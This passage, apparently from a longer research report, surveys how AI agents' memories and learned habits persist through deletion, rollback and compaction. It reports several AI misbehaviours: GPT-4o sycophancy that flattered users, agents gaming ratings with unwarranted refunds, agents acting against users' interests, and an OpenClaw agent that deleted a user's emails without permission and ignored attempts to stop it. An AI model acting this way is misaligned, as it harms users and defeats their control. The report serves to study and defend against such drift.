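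Forced exploration makes the agent try the alternative on some steps. In the worked example, forcing the alternative on 20% of steps lowers w only from 90 to 70 if its successes leave no trace. If its successes do leave a trace, the alternative gains weight and the habit's trace halves about every 250 steps, compared with about every 760 steps without forcing. Forcing doesn't directly erase earlier learning, but the agent does worse on the forced steps if the habit was the better choice.

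### Deleting records and their copies

Deleting a habit is faster than letting it decay, but only if the deletion is complete. If someone cuts the habit's weight from 90 to 1 while the system still scores the habit as a success, the habit returns to half of the agent's choices after about 37 steps, ignoring chance.

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested in *AfterDeleteBench* whether an agent could still give information after its original record was deleted. They gave an agent an invented secret code, let the memory system copy the record into a summary, and then deleted the original. When asked once for the code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, gave it correctly in 136 of 200 cases in one test set and 128 of 200 in another. Agents that had never seen the code always failed, as did agents whose memory contained no summaries.

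Three different models recovered the code without a complete copy, putting together its three parts from separate records in 62% to 99% of cases. Recovery fell to zero when the researchers also deleted every summary that drew on the original record and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining records. This worked because the test system had a complete log of where each summary came from. Tracing a habit would probably be harder, since an agent may have expressed it in many different notes.

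A filter stopped the agent from saving the code again but didn't remove the existing copies. Without the filter, an agent that recovered the code after an incomplete deletion could save it again, making it easier to recall later. In one test, Qwen repeated the code in a new session in all 76 cases when the agent had saved it again, and in 64 of 76 when it had not.

A test can also miss what remains. In one setup, 77 of 104 replies from another model, Mistral, contained the code, but the scoring program recorded no successes because the replies weren't in the required format. The test for lost abilities was too easy to reveal any damage, since the agents scored 100 out of 100 with or without the deletions. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,742 questions about 50 long dialogues to check whether an agent removes what a user asks it to forget and keeps the rest.

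Editing an agent's saved notes can undo a habit better than arguing with the agent. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, studied personal assistants that save a user's doubtful claims and rely on them in later chats. Across 16 models, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs if the agent had saved it and in 35.6% if it hadn't. The agents decided what to save, so the two groups weren't strictly comparable, but a gap of 28.4 percentage points remained when comparing runs of the same task.

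Mao and colleagues then tested corrections with one model, MiniMax-M3, in two assistant programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. The table shows how often later answers on the same subject relied on the claim.

| Correction between the two chats | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes back the claim | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
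| The user tells the agent to treat all notes as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

About three quarters of the saved claims stayed in the notes after the requests to correct or delete them, so deletion can't explain most of the improvement. The agents may have marked the claims as withdrawn. Treating all notes as unverified helped most, but it also weakens the good ones, a problem that Mao and colleagues leave to future work. Strongly instructing the agents beforehand not to save such claims worked about as well as editing the notes afterward.

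### Restoring an earlier version

Restoring an earlier version removes everything the system has learned since, so it works best when the behavior is recent. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the update had made it sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

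OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Recovery therefore took about five days from the first release and about two from the discovery.

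The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each beneficial when viewed alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive results and later called that decision wrong. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

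The rollback also removed any improvements from the update, which was meant to make better use of memory and include fresher data. Restoring old weights doesn't change what ChatGPT has saved about its users. OpenAI had seen this saved memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A rollback also leaves the reward unchanged, so training again in the same way could bring the behavior back. OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to test for sycophancy before each release.

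### Drift from accumulated experience

The GPT-4o update was a single change that OpenAI could reverse, but an agent that learns continuously may have no obvious point to return to. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested how ordinary experience affects an agent's safety. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving software problems and summarizing the strategies it had used. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this experience and 54.4% afterward, with the summaries in its context.

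Telling the agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it had to decide independently raised its refusal rate to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of the loss. The instruction left every record in place, so the agent kept what it had usefully learned but also kept the records that caused the problem.

The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then seemed to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. The exact timing is uncertain because each test had only ten requests. But one well-rated mistake apparently outweighed dozens of earlier rounds, which wouldn't have happened if the agent had relied on an average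 with a low decay rate.

In a more controlled test, researchers wrote 40 sets of past experiences for agents in sales, service, medicine and finance. On average, seven leading models acted against the interests of users or the business in 71.8% of cases. A reminder to use memories only for reference reduced this to 51.4%. Without any memory, the rate was zero.

Wiping the memory would therefore have solved this problem, but it would greatly reduce performance if the agent depends on what it has learned. In the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, retained experience raised the success rate by up to 21 percentage points. A less disruptive option is to handle a random 5% of tasks without memory and compare the results. With a 21-point gap, this would lower overall success by about one percentage point and could reveal a harmful habit early, provided someone checks safety as well as success.

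Deleting only the harmful record may be enough, but the records around it can also affect safety. In tests of personal assistants, *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) kept an agent's own risky workflow note the same and varied the amount of harmless memory around it. Safety violations generally increased as harmless memory accumulated. GPT-5.4's violation rate leveled off at 10% on one platform and reached 30% on another.

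Deleting notes does not affect a habit stored in the weights. Shao and colleagues found that models gradually became less safe when they trained on tasks they had generated themselves, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. A short phase of safety training afterward raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Such retraining also leaves memory files unchanged and can overwrite other skills. Similarly, when ants remained trapped after researchers removed their pheromone, the habit was stored somewhere the removal hadn't reached.

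### Rules that agents rarely use

Decay by age or use can remove information a system should keep, such as safety rules, users' prohibitions and records of rare disasters, because it seldom comes up. Suppose a hazard occurs at random about once a year, and a system deletes records after 30 days without use. A warning about the hazard has about an 8% chance of lasting until the next occurrence, because that occurrence would have to come within 30 days. If the system instead halves the warning's weight every 30 days, 0.02% of the weight is left after a year.

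According to the survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), simple rules for managing memory may discard information that is important but rarely used. The survey cites tests in which deletion based on a forgetting curve kept the memory store small and retrieval fast but substantially reduced performance. In *FSFM*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report as a success that their forgetting system retained over 70% of the high-value content in data from a China Mobile assistant. The system could still have lost more than a quarter of that content, which would be too much if the lost part included safety rules.

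Summarizing can remove a rule much sooner. When a conversation no longer fits in the model's context, many agents replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent ignored repeated attempts to stop it remotely, and she had to intervene physically.

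Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing until she said so. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, she wrote that this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost the instruction. Leftover instructions to "be proactive" may also have contributed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier deleted all the ones she could find, and thought she might have missed some.

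### Exempting rules from decay

The obvious remedy is to keep such rules outside the part of memory that decays or gets summarized. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested this with constraints like Yue's, using a separate program to extract them from the conversation and store them apart from the summary. The program retained over 90% of the constraints, and agents obeyed them in 93.4% to 96.3% of cases. *Governance Decay* (2026) also found that compaction deletes safety constraints and that "pinning" them (carrying them over unchanged) restores them. But it cites Gamage (2026), who found that agents obeyed prohibitions less as conversations grew longer and attributes this to weaker attention rather than deletion. Pinning a rule therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent follows it.

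For long-term memory, a designer first has to decide which records to protect, and how strictly. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) marks some medical memories as never to be forgotten. It compares a strict rule for setting the deletion threshold with a looser one that averages the loss of these memories over all types of memory:

| Rule | Share of store deleted | Deleted memories that were safe to forget | Never-forget memories lost |
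|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2.3% | 92.9% | 0.3% |
| Looser | 14.7% | 69.4% | 8.1% |

On the data used to set the threshold, the looser rule deleted 23.4% of the never-forget memories. Averaging hides such losses because the protected types are rare. If they made up 2% of all types, losing a quarter of them would raise the average loss by only half a percentage point. The strict rule avoids these losses but hardly reduces the size of the store.

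Scoring records by their results, as Simsek proposes with Memory Worth, could protect rarely used records without a list of exemptions. But a prohibition that has never come up has no results, so its score stays at the neutral 0.5. And if the agent correctly refuses a task because of a prohibition, the system may count the unfinished task as a failure and lower the prohibition's score.

In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a more comprehensive design called SSGM ("Stability and Safety Governed Memory"). The system rejects any new record that contradicts a set of protected core facts. When the agent searches its memory, the system hides records that the user isn't allowed to see or whose weight has fallen below a freshness threshold. It also keeps a permanent log of the original observations, which can be used to correct or restore the working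 memory.

The log is meant to stop errors from accumulating as the agent rewrites its notes. For example, a liking for mildly spicy food might become a love of very spicy food after several summaries. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, 1,000 rewrites can add up to 1,000ε. Checking against the log every 20 rewrites limits the error to about 20ε, plus any error the check leaves. The proof assumes the check works, but making it work is the difficult part. Lam and colleagues present SSGM as a conceptual design, with hypotheses for others to test.

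SSGM also leaves two gaps. The core facts block contradictory records, but the published formula for searching memory doesn't exempt any record from the freshness threshold. With a half-life of 30 days and a threshold of 10%, the agent would stop seeing a rule after about 100 days without use. The permanent log also keeps a copy of everything, so rebuilding the memory from it could bring back a record that a user had deleted or a bad habit that a developer had removed.

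The main objection to exempting records is that they can become outdated too. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that strict protection could make an agent reject legitimate changes, such as a user's new address, and that telling an update from an error is still an open problem. Prohibitions can also become outdated. An instruction to do nothing until told otherwise has to end when the user gives permission, and a ban on software releases over a holiday should end with the holiday.

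Letting agents choose their own exemptions is also risky. In 38.8% of the runs that Mao and colleagues examined, the agent recorded a claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning a passing opinion into a stable preference. An exemption could make such a mistake permanent, and it would also preserve a false memory that someone had planted. SSGM therefore checks the source of each record. Each exempt record could also have an owner and a review date, so that a person decides whether it still applies. People should be able to review a few dozen rules this way, but not thousands of records.
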